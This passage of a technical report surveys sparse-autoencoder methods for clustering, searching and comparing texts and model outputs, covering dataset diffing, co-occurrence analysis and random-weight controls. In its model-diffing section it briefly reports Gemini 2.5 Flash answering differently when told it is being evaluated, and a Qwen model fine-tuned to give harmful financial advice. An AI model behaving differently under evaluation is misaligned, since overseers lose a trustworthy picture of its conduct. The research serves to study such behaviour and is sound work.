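Both kinds of embedding grouped the solutions by the content of the problem, despite the request to the second encoder. Only the filtered SAE codes grouped them by how the solution was written. Average accuracy was lower for the SAE clusters (68%) than for the two embeddings (78% and 79%). But accuracy only measures how recognisable the clusters are from their descriptions, so a cluster about money can score well and still be of little use to an analyst interested in reasoning style.

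Jiang and colleagues also measured how distinct each cluster was in the dense embedding space, using a z-score relative to random groups of solutions. A more negative score means a more distinct cluster. The SAE clusters scored between −2 and −4, and the dense clusters between −16 and −46. The dense clusters had an advantage because the algorithm formed them in that space. The SAE clusters were still slightly more distinct than random groups, so the dense embeddings contained at least a little information about style.

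This experiment compares activation codes with dense embeddings, not with codes from an embedding SAE. An embedding SAE would also let the analyst drop the latents about money and time, but whether enough latents for reasoning style would remain is an open question. Shin and Kim, for example, used their embedding SAE to remove a latent for industrial safety from a search query about updated safety guidelines. The top result dropped to ninth place, and sentences about changes in regulations moved up.

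Filtering only partly explains why activation codes produce different clusters. With all latents included, the Llama codes grouped film descriptions by how they began, for example with "The story of" or the main character's name. Dense embeddings grouped the same descriptions mostly by kind of story, such as war or crime. Activation codes evidently give a lot of weight to form, which would be a problem for an analyst who wanted to group films by genre.

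Filtering also worked less well on the film descriptions. When Jiang and colleagues asked for clusters based on how characters were described, the five SAE clusters had accuracies between 17% and 71%, where guessing would score about 20%. The instruction-tuned embedding's clusters had accuracies between 34% and 87%, but they were still largely about genre.

Results for sentiment were also mixed. On 960 news paragraphs that a language model had written to vary in topic, sentiment, time frame and style, the SAE codes could separate each property more precisely than the embeddings could. On real tweets with human labels for sentiment or emotion, neither the codes nor the embeddings produced clusters that matched the labels. Jiang and colleagues tried different descriptions and numbers of latents, but none of the combinations they tried worked. They note that models fine-tuned for these tasks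 perform well.

They suggest that the number of latents per emotion is part of the problem. Suppose an SAE has 30 latents for kinds of sadness and three for surprise. A tweet about grief and one about homesickness might activate different sadness latents and share none, while most surprised tweets would share at least one. The clustering algorithm would then split sadness into several groups. The codes can contain the right concepts and still give the wrong clusters, because neither the language model nor the SAE learned how similar two texts should be. For known categories like these, an analyst would do better to train a classifier on labelled examples.

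### Searching for a property

Jiang and colleagues searched for properties of texts, such as whether a chatbot's answer contains a disclaimer or a story breaks the fourth wall, whereas most search systems look for texts about a subject. The researchers took 10,000 texts from each of six datasets, wrote 30 to 50 queries per dataset, and had a language model judge which texts matched.

The method first finds latents whose labels are close to the query, then uses a language model to select and rank the relevant ones. Each text's score is a weighted sum of its values for these latents. A temperature setting determines how much weight lower-ranked latents get.

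The strongest baseline used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. A language model wrote 18 short phrases that might occur in a matching text, and the search combined the results for all of them. The table gives mean average precision over all queries. The last column combines the embedding and SAE rankings in a way that favours texts ranked high in either.

| Dataset | Dense embedding | SAE code | Combined |
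|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts to chatbots | 0.412 | 0.361 | **0.470** |
| Chatbot answers | 0.373 | 0.418 | **0.476** |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | **0.409** | 0.396 |
| The Pile (mixed texts) | 0.446 | 0.443 | **0.530** |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | **0.585** |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | **0.496** |

The SAE codes did clearly better than dense embeddings on three datasets, clearly worse on prompts, and about equally well on the other two. The comparison again did not include an embedding SAE. Jiang and colleagues chose the number of phrases and the temperature that worked best on average across these same datasets, so both methods might do somewhat worse on new ones.

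Combining the rankings helped on five datasets, which suggests that embeddings and SAE codes find partly different texts. On reasoning traces, the combined ranking did worse than the SAE codes alone. The embedding was furthest behind on this dataset, so its ranking may have pushed relevant texts down. Reasoning traces can be long, and a single vector may capture little of a step that takes up one sentence. For the top ten results alone, the combined ranking and the SAE codes were almost equal, with 63.0% and 62.7% relevant texts.

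The differences are larger on individual queries. One query was for answers in which the model repeats itself or seems stuck in a loop. The embedding search without added phrases returned texts about such problems, including one on corrupted context memory. The SAE search returned texts that looped, such as a recipe that kept listing the same diced tomato and onion. Its top latent was labelled "Model is stuck in a repetitive output loop".

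The table shows some of the queries with the largest gains and losses in average precision. For these, Jiang and colleagues used the best settings for each dataset.

| Query | Dataset | Dense embedding | SAE code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches or mixes languages | Prompts | 0.235 | 0.810 |
| Contains emojis or emoticons | Prompts | 0.066 | 0.480 |
| Answer stuck in a loop | Answers | 0.129 | 0.532 |
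| Has a question-and-answer format | The Pile | 0.513 | 0.945 |
| Imagines a diagram or shape | Reasoning traces | 0.192 | 0.667 |
| Includes time travel | Short stories | 0.386 | 0.721 |
| Asks for a fictional story | Prompts | 0.719 | 0.110 |
| Asks for humour | Prompts | 0.860 | 0.443 |
| Answer is brief | Answers | 0.657 | 0.434 |
| Contains a programming question | The Pile | 0.759 | 0.197 |
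| Includes an AI or robot | Short stories | 0.579 | 0.267 |

Many of the gains are for format or wording, such as emojis and mixed languages, though the gain for time travel is for content. Many of the losses are for broad kinds of content. A story can include a robot without discussing artificial intelligence as a technology, which was the subject of the top latent for that query. The top latent for the programming question was about a user asking for mathematical or programming explanations, which may suit chats better than the forum posts and code in the Pile.

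The SAE search can also confuse a property with a discussion of it. In a search for brief answers, the top latent was about instructions to be brief. Brevity is a property of the whole answer and need not show in any single token, so taking the maximum over tokens detects it poorly, and counting the words would work better than either method.

When an embedding search fails on a query, the embeddings may still contain the relevant information. For example, the embedding of a looping recipe could differ consistently from that of a normal recipe, but a query about loops has an embedding close to those of other sentences about loops rather than to those of looping recipes. A latent with a good label avoids this problem because the search compares the query with the label, then finds texts that activate the latent. This would also work with an embedding SAE if it had a suitable latent. The retrieval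 results therefore show that labelled latents have an advantage over direct comparison of embeddings, but they leave open whether activations are a better source than embeddings.

### When the dictionary has no latent for a concept

A vector can contain a concept that its SAE does not represent. Jiang and colleagues planted ten Croatian texts full of emojis among 990 other texts and looked for latents that tended to occur together. Finding the link between Croatian and emojis requires a latent for emojis and one for Croatian, or at least for Slavic languages. Their Llama SAE with 65,536 latents recovered the link. An SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents did not, and none of its labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic". A larger SAE for the same model, with about 65,000 latents, recovered some of the planted links, though with much more noise.

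Both Gemma SAEs used the same language model, so model size can't explain why the wider one did better. In the search tests, wider SAEs also did better, as did larger models, but width had the larger effect. With about 16,000 latents each, SAEs for Gemma models of 2 billion and 9 billion parameters did about equally well.

A missing label is weaker evidence that a concept wasn't recovered than a missing latent is. A latent might respond to Croatian but be labelled something like "non-English text". Even a correctly labelled latent can miss some examples through feature absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive on cases that a more specific latent covers. For example, a latent for romance might not activate on wedding scenes if weddings have their own latent. Searching for a broad concept with only a few latents would then miss many texts.

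Embedding SAEs face the same limits and usually have far fewer latents. HypotheSAEs would use 64 latents for 1,000 texts. The ten Croatian texts might get their own latent, because a different language could change the embedding a lot, or they could share one with other foreign-language texts. Whether a ready-made activation SAE has a latent for Croatian depends on whether its own training data contained enough Croatian text, not on how many Croatian texts are in the study collection.

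With enough text, an embedding SAE can also represent rare concepts. In Shin and Kim's Wikipedia SAE, the median latent was active in about one sentence in 100,000, or roughly 38 of the 3.8 million sentences. The average is about one in 380, given *k* = 32 and 12,288 latents, so a few very common latents must account for most of the activations. Some latents are very specific, such as the one for the Ramones. An SAE trained on embeddings of 1,000 complaints has far too few texts to learn this kind of detail.

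The text used for training and labelling also matters for activation SAEs. On biology abstracts, the chat-trained Llama SAE had an average precision of 0.162 for a query about engineered biological systems such as gene circuits, against 0.440 for the dense embedding. The SAE's top latent covered genetic modification and bioengineering in general. But the SAE codes did worst relative to embeddings on the prompts dataset, so training on chats did not guarantee good results on chats.

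Before relying on an SAE, an analyst can test whether it represents a specific concept by running it on a few dozen texts that contain the concept and a similar number that lack it but match in subject and length. If some latent is active in most of the first group and few of the second, the SAE represents the concept, whatever the latent's label. If no latent separates the groups this way, the analyst can train a simple classifier on the dense vectors the SAE takes as input to see whether they contain the concept. If they do, a wider SAE or one trained on more relevant text may recover it. If the classifier fails even with plenty of examples, it is better to try a different encoder or reader model.

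## What the codes show about a model's behaviour

A latent can separate texts that contain a concept from texts that lack it and still reveal nothing about the model that the analyst wants to understand. Suppose a company suspects that its support chatbot gives worse answers to customers who make spelling mistakes. The chatbot is the subject model, and the analyst has an SAE with a latent labelled "spelling mistakes". The analyst could make four claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

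- **The text has the property.** Some of the messages contain spelling mistakes, as anyone can check by reading them.
- **The vector encodes it.** The latent, or a classifier trained on the vectors, distinguishes messages with mistakes from messages without.
- **The subject model represents it.** The chatbot's own activations distinguish the two kinds of message.
- **The subject model uses it.** This difference in the activations changes the chatbot's answers.

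A model may represent a property without using it for the task in question. Most language models probably learn to encode in their activations how badly a message is spelled, because this helps them predict the next word, but their advice about refunds doesn't necessarily depend on the spelling.

The analyst can also send each message to the chatbot twice, once as written and once with the spelling corrected, and compare the answers. If the corrected messages get better answers, the chatbot's behaviour depends on spelling. This is a causal finding that requires neither an SAE nor access to the activations, but it does not show which part of the activations is responsible.

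The table shows which claims each source of vectors can support, assuming that the latent's label has passed a test.

| Source of the vectors | Text has it | Vector encodes it | Subject represents it | Subject uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate text encoder | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A separate reader model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The subject model's activations | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a control for untrained models | Only with an intervention |
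| Embeddings from a search model under study | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for its rankings |

### Why a reader model reveals little about the subject

Codes from a separate reader model support the same conclusions about a chatbot as codes from a text encoder, even though they are computed from activations. If an analyst passes the customers' messages through Llama 3.3 70B and the spelling latent activates, then Llama represents spelling mistakes. If the chatbot runs on a different model, the analyst learns no more about that model's internals than if the codes had come from text-embedding-3-small. A larger reader may detect the mistakes more reliably, but that only strengthens the claim that the messages contain them.

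Jiang and colleagues describe their work as interpreting data, in contrast to the usual practice of training an SAE on the model under study. Their findings about differences between models' outputs are therefore about the models' behaviour.

Activations do describe the model being studied when that same model reads the text. A model like Llama processes text from left to right, so giving it the full original prompt followed by its own answer should reproduce the activations it had while writing that answer, apart from small rounding differences. The activations will differ if the analyst leaves out a hidden system prompt or uses a different version of the model.

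### Search rankings that follow from the embedding

A dense retriever embeds a query and all documents, then ranks the documents by the dot product of their embeddings with the query's. If the retriever's encoder is the subject model, an embedding SAE works on the vectors that the subject model itself produces. The ranking depends only on these vectors, so the analyst can calculate how much each latent contributes to it.

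Let *e<sub>d</sub>* be a document's embedding, *w<sub>j</sub>* the decoder direction of latent *j*, and *r<sub>d</sub>* the residual, which is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. By definition,

$$e_d = \sum_j z_{d,j}\,w_j + b_{dec} + r_d$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with the query's embedding *e<sub>q</sub>* gives

$$e_q \cdot e_d = \sum_j z_{d,j}\,(e_q \cdot w_j) + e_q \cdot b_{dec} + e_q \cdot r_d$$

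The score is now the sum of one term per latent, a bias term and a residual term. The bias term is the same for every document, so only the latent terms and the residual term can affect the ranking for a given query.

In an invented example, a query about tiredness caused by low iron has a dot product of 0.8 with the direction of a latent for iron and 0.6 with the direction of a latent for tiredness. Passage A, about iron mining, has a value of 0.9 for iron and zero for tiredness. Passage B, about anaemia, has 0.4 for iron and 0.6 for tiredness.

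| | Iron | Tiredness | Bias | Residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 0.72 | 0 | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.84 |
| Passage B | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.96 |

Passage B ranks first. Without the residual, passage A would score 0.86 and passage B 0.82, so A would rank first. An explanation that lists only latents would suggest the wrong order.

The score is linear in the document's embedding, so subtracting a latent's contribution from that embedding lowers the score by exactly that latent's term. The analyst can therefore calculate the effect without running the intervention. If the system uses cosine similarity and rescales the edited vector to length one, the other terms change as well. This explains only the ranking step, not how the encoder turned the text into the embedding.

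The split is also exact for any set of directions, even random ones, because the residual contains whatever is left. The split is informative only if the residual is small enough not to matter much and the latents have clear meanings. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* tests both conditions on SimLM, using SAEs with 24,576 latents trained on embeddings of 8.8 million web passages and half a million queries.

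To test the effect of the residuals, the researchers removed them all at once by replacing the embeddings with their reconstructions, then searched again. The table shows the results on a standard set of web queries. MRR@10 is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none is in the top ten, averaged over all queries. Recall is the share of relevant passages that appear in the top 1,000. The rank correlation, measured on two other query sets, compares the new order of passages with the original one.

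| Embeddings | MRR@10 | Recall | Rank correlation | Intruder found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.411 | 0.986 | – | 46% |
| Reconstructed, *k* = 32 | 0.328 | 0.964 | 0.93 | 86% |
| Reconstructed, *k* = 48 | 0.338 | 0.968 | 0.93 | 83% |
| Reconstructed, *k* = 64 | 0.347 | 0.973 | 0.95 | 81% |
| Reconstructed, *k* = 128 | 0.371 | 0.980 | 0.96 | 76% |

The last column measures whether individual latents have clear meanings. GPT-4.1 mini read nine passages that strongly activate a latent and one that does not, and had to identify the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. For the original embeddings, the test used single coordinates instead of latents.

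With *k* = 32, the reconstructions kept almost all relevant passages in the top 1,000, but MRR@10 fell by a fifth. The residual therefore matters most for the order of the results near the top. Raising *k* to 128 halved this loss but made the latents harder to interpret. Two other retrievers, TAS-B and GTR-T5, showed a similar pattern. On a related measure of ranking quality, they kept 71–80% of their original scores with *k* = 32 and 86–93% with *k* = 128.

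Replacing the whole embedding tests all the latents together, so it can't show that any single latent affects searches as its label implies. The edits to individual latents by O'Neill and colleagues and by Shin and Kim are better evidence of such effects.

The study also asked six graduate students to predict SimLM's rankings. For each of 600 pairs of passages, they saw the query, both passages, and the descriptions and values of the active latents, then guessed which passage SimLM had ranked higher. They were right more than 90% of the time in each of three settings. One setting paired an irrelevant passage that SimLM had retrieved with a relevant one that it had missed, so choosing the more relevant passage would have been wrong. The students were right on 92% of these pairs. No group did the task without the descriptions, so it is unclear how much the descriptions helped.

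These explanations multiply each latent's value in the exact split by a weight that is higher for rare latents, so the values no longer add up to SimLM's score. In a passage about prices in the 1960s, a latent for definitions of concepts had a raw value of 4.94, more than five times that of the latent for financial benchmarks from 1960. After weighting, the definitions latent's value dropped to zero. The weighting makes the list a better summary of the passage, and a latent that is about equally active everywhere would hardly change the ranking anyway.

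In one failed search, for "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM ranked a passage about immune defences highly and left the correct passage, about viruses, out of the top 1,000. The researchers attribute this to a latent for the immune system that the query shares with the wrong passage. A latent for viruses that need host cells is active in the correct passage but inactive in the query. However, it can still raise the passage's score if its direction is close to the query's embedding. To check the researchers' explanation, an analyst could calculate how much each of the two latents contributes to the passages' scores and see whether removing the one for the immune system would put the passages in the right order.

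### A classifier's predictions and errors

For most models, the step from activations to behaviour is not a dot product. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for studying text classifiers through SAEs trained on the classifiers' activations. The paper's example uses BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, to sort news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The model's activations have 768 dimensions, and the SAE has 6,144 latents, of which 8 are active per token.

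SAEfarer counts an article as activating a latent if at least one of its tokens does. For each latent, it builds a confusion matrix, a table of the predicted and true categories of the activating articles. The user can rank latents by any entry of this table, by all errors, or by all articles with a given prediction. For example, if 30 of the 200 articles that activate a latent are Sci/Tech articles that the classifier assigned to Business, the latent scores 15% for that error. A separate plot shows how the average predicted probabilities change with the latent's value.

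One latent activated on articles containing sports statistics, and the classifier almost always gave those articles a high probability of being Sports. Another correlated with Sci/Tech articles that the classifier had misclassified as Business. Users therefore have a short list of concepts to investigate instead of thousands of latents.

Like a binarised code, the ranking treats weak and strong activations alike, even though they can reflect different content. One latent activated most strongly on nuclear weapons, but more weakly on words about international conflict in general. An analyst should therefore check the error rate among strongly activating articles separately.

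Five PhD students explored the news classifier with SAEfarer for 30 minutes each. Some found latents with high error rates where the classifier's confusion seemed reasonable. They couldn't tell whether the classifier or the dataset's labels were wrong, because SAEfarer showed only short snippets. Some also doubted the quality of the SAE, partly because they couldn't always get a latent to activate on texts of their own. A snippet pasted in without the rest of its article can activate a latent differently.

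The codes come from the subject model, but the ranking doesn't depend on that. An analyst could use an embedding SAE or a separate reader to compute the same confusion matrices, which require only the articles that activate each latent and the classifier's predictions. If the classifier tends to label articles about technology companies' profits as Business, codes from any of these sources could reveal it. Using the classifier's own activations also lets the analyst change a latent inside the classifier. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that their rankings show correlation, not causal impact.

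### Changing a latent, and what the reconstruction leaves out

Suppose that articles activating a latent for company profits often end up under Business. The classifier might use this latent, or it might use another one for stock prices that is active in the same articles. To find out, the analyst can subtract the profits latent's contribution from the activation *x* at every token:

$$x' = x - z_j w_j$$

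The remaining layers then run on *x′*. If many predictions change from Business to Sci/Tech, the classifier uses this direction. The analyst should also subtract vectors of the same length in other directions, because any large change may disturb the predictions. If the predictions don't change, the classifier may still use the concept, since a duplicate latent could carry the same information.

Alternatively, the analyst can set the latent to zero in the code and pass the decoded vector on. This replaces *x* with *x̂* − *z<sub>j</sub>w<sub>j</sub>*, which removes both the latent's contribution and the reconstruction error *x* − *x̂*. If the prediction changes, either removal could be the cause. To isolate the latent's effect, the analyst would have to compare this prediction with the one from the full reconstruction *x̂*.

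Part of the error is systematic rather than noise, so it may not be harmless. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and found that a linear regression on the activations predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. This implies that the SAEs mostly fail to learn certain directions. Larger SAEs also had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, widening the SAEs while keeping the number of active latents fixed barely changed the size of the error that a linear regression could not predict, so a wider SAE might not remove it.

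Engels and colleagues then intervened in the subject model to test the error's effect. The predictable and unpredictable parts of the error both worsened next-token prediction roughly in proportion to their size. The model's behaviour therefore depends on information that the latents leave out, and the model may represent and use a concept even when no latent for it activates.

### Latents from untrained models

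A latent in the subject model's own activations might also reflect patterns in the text that any network would preserve, trained or not. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on language models with random weights.

The experiments used five versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The first had its trained weights. The second had random numbers of the same mean and variance in place of all those weights, and the third had them everywhere except in the layers that convert between tokens and vectors. The fourth was the model before any training. The fifth, a control, was a trained model that received fresh random vectors in place of its usual token vectors, so the same word had a different vector each time.

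One study labelled 100 latents per SAE and tested the labels by marking tokens in example passages. A language model had to decide from the label whether the marked tokens really activate the latent. In many settings, labels for latents from random models scored about as well as those for latents from the trained model, especially for the largest models. The control scored close to chance.

A random network can produce such latents because it still treats the same word consistently. Suppose that each input vector is a sum of a few directions, *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is sparse and the columns of *D* are the directions. A random layer *W* turns it into

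$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions are new, but *z* is the same sparse list, which an SAE may be able to recover. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, and toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that these steps can preserve or even strengthen the sparse structure.

The trained and random models nevertheless had different kinds of latents. The researchers measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if latents there respond to more abstract concepts. In the random models it stayed low, so most latents responded to one or a few tokens. A label such as "the word 'file'" is easy to write and test, which would explain the high scores.

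Several commenters in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the study, make the same point. One blames the evaluation method and bets that latents from random networks are much worse than those from real language models. Another mentions a latent that tracks a token's position and would not appear with random weights. Commenters also note that Bricken and colleagues had already run this control in 2023, when they trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. They found that many latents activated on single tokens, while the others activated on seemingly arbitrary pieces of LaTeX or code and had no sensible interpretation.

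The study's conclusion is about average scores, so it is compatible with these replies and with SAEs finding more in trained models. To support a claim that a subject model has learned a concept, an analyst could train the same kind of SAE on a randomised copy of the model and check whether it has a latent that detects the concept equally well. This control matters much less for analysing a text collection, because a latent that activates on the word "refund" finds complaints about refunds whether or not it depends on anything the reader model learned.

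The features of an SAE trained on text embeddings may also reflect the text itself rather than what the encoder has learned. The average of random token vectors works much like a word count, and an SAE trained on such averages could probably still find topics, because words from the same topic tend to occur together. An analyst who wants to know what an encoder has learned could therefore compare its SAE with one trained on embeddings from an untrained encoder.

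Shen's random dictionary, described earlier, leaves the language model intact and randomises the SAE instead. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains only part of the SAE, freezing either its encoder or its decoder. Replacing a model's activations with reconstructions from these partly frozen SAEs disturbed its predictions only modestly more than using reconstructions from fully trained ones. A version whose decoder directions could change slightly came close to the fully trained SAEs and sometimes beat them. A model's good performance on an SAE's reconstructions is therefore weak evidence that the individual latents match concepts the model has learned.

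### From training data to a model's answers

When a model's training data is public, an analyst can search it for patterns the model may have learned, then test the model for them. Jiang and colleagues did this with Tulu-3, which was made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of prompts and answers. They ran 10,000 of these pairs through their usual reader model and looked for latents in the prompts that tended to occur with particular latents in the answers.

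Latents for maths, lists and the typesetting language LaTeX in the prompts correlated with latents for hope in the answers, because many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The phrase came from a formatting instruction to the model that generated the data. A language model used to search for correlations in the same data did not find this one.

The researchers compared different parts of the dataset and identified five features of prompts that might trigger the phrase. They then wrote new prompts with different combinations of these features and collected Tulu-3's answers. Tulu-3 had learned the phrase, and used it when a problem had several parts and involved a character. Such prompts sometimes triggered it even when the task was coding. Prompts with a single part and no character triggered it less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another fine-tuned version of the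 same base model, never used it.

The hypothesis about Tulu-3 came from the SAE, but the evidence for it comes from changing the prompts and reading the answers. That evidence would be just as strong if the hypothesis had come from an embedding SAE or a count of repeated phrases. A count could easily have found the fixed phrase, but not its link to prompts with several parts and a character. An embedding might only weakly represent one short sentence in a long answer, but nobody has tested whether an embedding SAE would find this pattern.

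The experiment also doesn't show how Tulu-3 represents these prompts internally. The training data very plausibly caused the habit, given how odd the phrase is. Removing the phrase from the data and repeating the fine-tuning would test this directly.

### Adding models' probabilities to the vectors

Another method includes the subject model's behaviour in the SAE's input. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) look for contexts in which one language model predicts words better than another. They pass a large collection of texts through Longformer, a separate language model, and take its last hidden state for each word, which has 768 numbers. They then append the probabilities that the two subject models gave to that word, making 770. In this report's terms, Longformer is a reader model, and its word vectors are closer to activations than to text embeddings.

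Only two of the 770 numbers in each input are the subject models' probabilities, so an SAE could ignore these two and still reconstruct the input well. Tjuatja and Neubig therefore scale up the probabilities until they make up 70% of the input's magnitude. They train an SAE with 3,000 latents on about 80 million words. For each latent, they take up to 50 words that activate it most strongly, and keep the latent only if the models' probabilities for these words differ clearly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes and checks the latents' labels, and the researchers correct or discard those that don't fit.

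In a comparison of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the larger models were better at predicting rare styles, such as archaic spelling and dialect. Llama 2's chat version predicted the texts worse overall than the base model (perplexity of 13.9 against 9.9), but 17 of the 26 latents for this pair marked contexts in which the chat version did better, including conversational phrases and exclamation marks after emotional statements.

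The method needs both models' probabilities but not their activations, and its findings are about behaviour. These findings need to be checked on new text. Since the probabilities are part of the input, a latent can activate strongly on a word because one model predicted it better. The gap between the models on the latent's top words is then partly a result of how the method chose those words.

Tjuatja and Neubig tested some of the findings on text that the models generated. They used the latents to choose eight strings, such as tabs, commas and "https", that they expected either Llama 2 13B or OLMo 2 13B to produce more often than the other. They compared 500 texts from each model. Six of the eight differences were in the expected direction and significant at the 0.05 level. The difference for a piece of HTML code was not significant, and "morrow", from the old spelling "to-morrow", did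 not occur at all. In a larger sample of 5,000 generated texts, "morrow" occurred 20 times with Llama and never with OLMo.

The researchers don't mention a correction for multiple tests. Dividing 0.05 by seven, the number of tests that gave a result, lowers the threshold to about 0.007, which only tabs, "https" and commas meet. The eight strings are also simple enough to count, but for a latent such as the one for common idioms in casual dialogue, an analyst would need a language model or a person to judge whether each generated text contains the concept.

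## Comparing groups of texts and testing what is found

Comparing two groups of texts latent by latent can produce 65,536 differences, and some will be large by chance. The analyst therefore has to find promising differences and then test whether they are real. Tjuatja and Neubig tested eight differences between two models.

### Finding differences with activation codes

Jiang and colleagues call the first step dataset diffing. For each latent, they calculate the share of texts in each group that activate it, subtract one share from the other, and rank the latents by the result. If a latent is active in 300 of 1,000 answers from one model and 120 of 1,000 from another, the difference is 18 percentage points. To compare one model with several others, they subtract the highest share among the others, which favours properties that set the first model apart from all of them. If a latent is active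 in 40% of the first model's answers and in 10%, 15% and 35% of three other models' answers, it scores 5 points.

The first test of this method used film descriptions labelled by genre and one model's answers to the same questions in different tones, so the differences within each dataset were known. GPT-5 rated how well the five highest-ranked latents matched the known difference, on the same 0-to-1 scale of surface similarity as in the HypotheSAEs tests. The ratings averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. Some matches were indirect. For example, one top latent for an "organised" tone was about transitions between questions and answers in educational content.

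For real comparisons, Jiang and colleagues add three steps. They relabel the 200 latents with the largest differences, because a wrong label would cause errors in the later steps. A language model then condenses the new labels into at most ten hypotheses. Finally, a judge model reads every answer and marks whether it has each hypothesised property, so the reported difference comes from the judge's marks, not the latents.

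They used this procedure to compare Grok-4 with nine other frontier models on 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4 stood out for clarifying ambiguities (a difference of 20 points) and inviting further interaction (46 points). For example, when a riddle about a carton of eggs ended by asking how many had left "the basket", Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had never mentioned a basket. They also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash coding problems with and without a system prompt telling it that it was being evaluated. With the prompt, structured thinking was 19 points more common and formal definitions 18 points.

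The same counts can show trends. Jiang and colleagues looked for latents that became more frequent across five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Each generation gave more nuanced explanations than the last, mentioning trade-offs, and GPT-4.1 was the first to offer personalised follow-ups.

Their two baselines used no SAE. In both, a language model compared the answers to each prompt and listed the differences. The researchers summarised these lists in one baseline and clustered them in the other. On average, the differences verified by the judge were larger for the SAE's hypotheses, and the baselines used 2 to 8 times as many tokens. This gap in token use grows with the number of comparisons because the SAE codes can be reused. To compare every pair of ten models on 1,000 prompts, a reader model processes 10,000 answers once, while a language model that reads answers in pairs processes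 45,000 pairs.

### Finding concepts that occur together

Codes can also reveal correlations within one collection, such as French texts that all contain emojis. Jiang and colleagues measure how strongly two latents are associated with normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

Here *p(i)* is the share of texts that activate latent *i*, and *p(i, j)* is the share that activate both *i* and *j*. The value is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they are only ever active together. Most high values are uninteresting, such as the one for "dog" and "pet", so the method keeps only pairs whose labels have dissimilar embeddings.

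Jiang and colleagues tested this method on the ten Croatian texts with emojis described earlier. They also planted baseball rules explained in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The Llama SAE recovered these additional links as well, while the language model found them only in some shuffled orders. Suppose a latent for Croatian is active in exactly the ten planted Croatian texts, and one for emojis is active in those ten and ten others. The ratio inside the logarithm is 0.01/(0.01 × 0.02) = 50, and the NPMI is 3.91/4.61, or 0.85. If the emoji latent were active in 200 texts, the NPMI would drop to 0.35, well below the 0.6 cut-off that Jiang and colleagues give for their tests on real data.

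In 5,000 internet comments, latents for offensive language co-occurred with latents for race, gender and religion. In a sample of the Pile, latents for questions and answers co-occurred with latents for software, because the Pile includes many StackExchange discussions. To check these results, Jiang and colleagues relabelled both latents in each pair, had a judge mark the two concepts in a sample of texts, and recalculated the NPMI. Pairs from the SAE generally kept higher NPMI values than pairs from a language model or a topic model.

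Rare latents can get a perfect NPMI score by chance. If two latents are each active in only one text, and it is the same text, their NPMI is 1. Suppose 2,000 latents are each active in a single text out of 1,000. They form about 2 million pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being active in the same text, so about 2,000 pairs would have a perfect score by chance. An analyst can avoid this by requiring a minimum number of shared texts, such as five.

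### How a better language-model baseline changes the result

An SAE's advantage depends partly on how good the comparison method is. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares an improved language-model method with an adapted SAE method. In the language-model method, a language model lists the differences between two answers to each prompt. The researchers then embed and cluster these differences, and a language model summarises each cluster as one hypothesis. The adapted SAE method also takes the prompt into account when extracting latents. The researchers used both methods to generate hypotheses from answers to 1,000 real user prompts, then tested the hypotheses on 500 other prompts.

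For each hypothesis and held-out prompt, a judge decides whether the behaviour is stronger in the model that the hypothesis names, stronger in the other model, or absent from both. Let *n*<sub>+</sub> and *n*<sub>−</sub> be the number of prompts with the first and second verdicts, out of *n*. Frequency and accuracy are

$$f = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{acc} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}$$

Kempf and colleagues separate frequency and accuracy because a single difference in frequency mixes them. With these verdicts, the difference is (*n*<sub>+</sub> − *n*<sub>−</sub>)/*n* = *f*(2 acc − 1). A behaviour that appears on 20% of prompts and always in the expected model scores 0.2. So does one that appears on every prompt but in the expected model only 60% of the time, even though it barely separates the models.

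The other three measures are how interesting a hypothesis is, how abstract it is, and whether the judge accepts it on the texts that produced it. Three language models rate interest and abstraction on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Comparison | Found by both | Language-model method only | SAE method only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice | Much shorter answers; invented facts | Aggressive growth strategies |
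| Gemma 2 9B before and after training to assume a female user | Shorter, less detailed answers | Invented facts | Patterns at the end of texts |
| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables and headings in the newer one | – | An explicit finding of more mathematical notation |

The two methods were close on frequency, accuracy and interest. The language model's hypotheses were consistently more abstract, and the judge usually accepted more of them. For the Gemini models, the language-model method identified tables that organise information, while the SAE method identified the pipe and hyphen characters that form tables in Markdown. A direct count confirmed the change, finding tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer version's.

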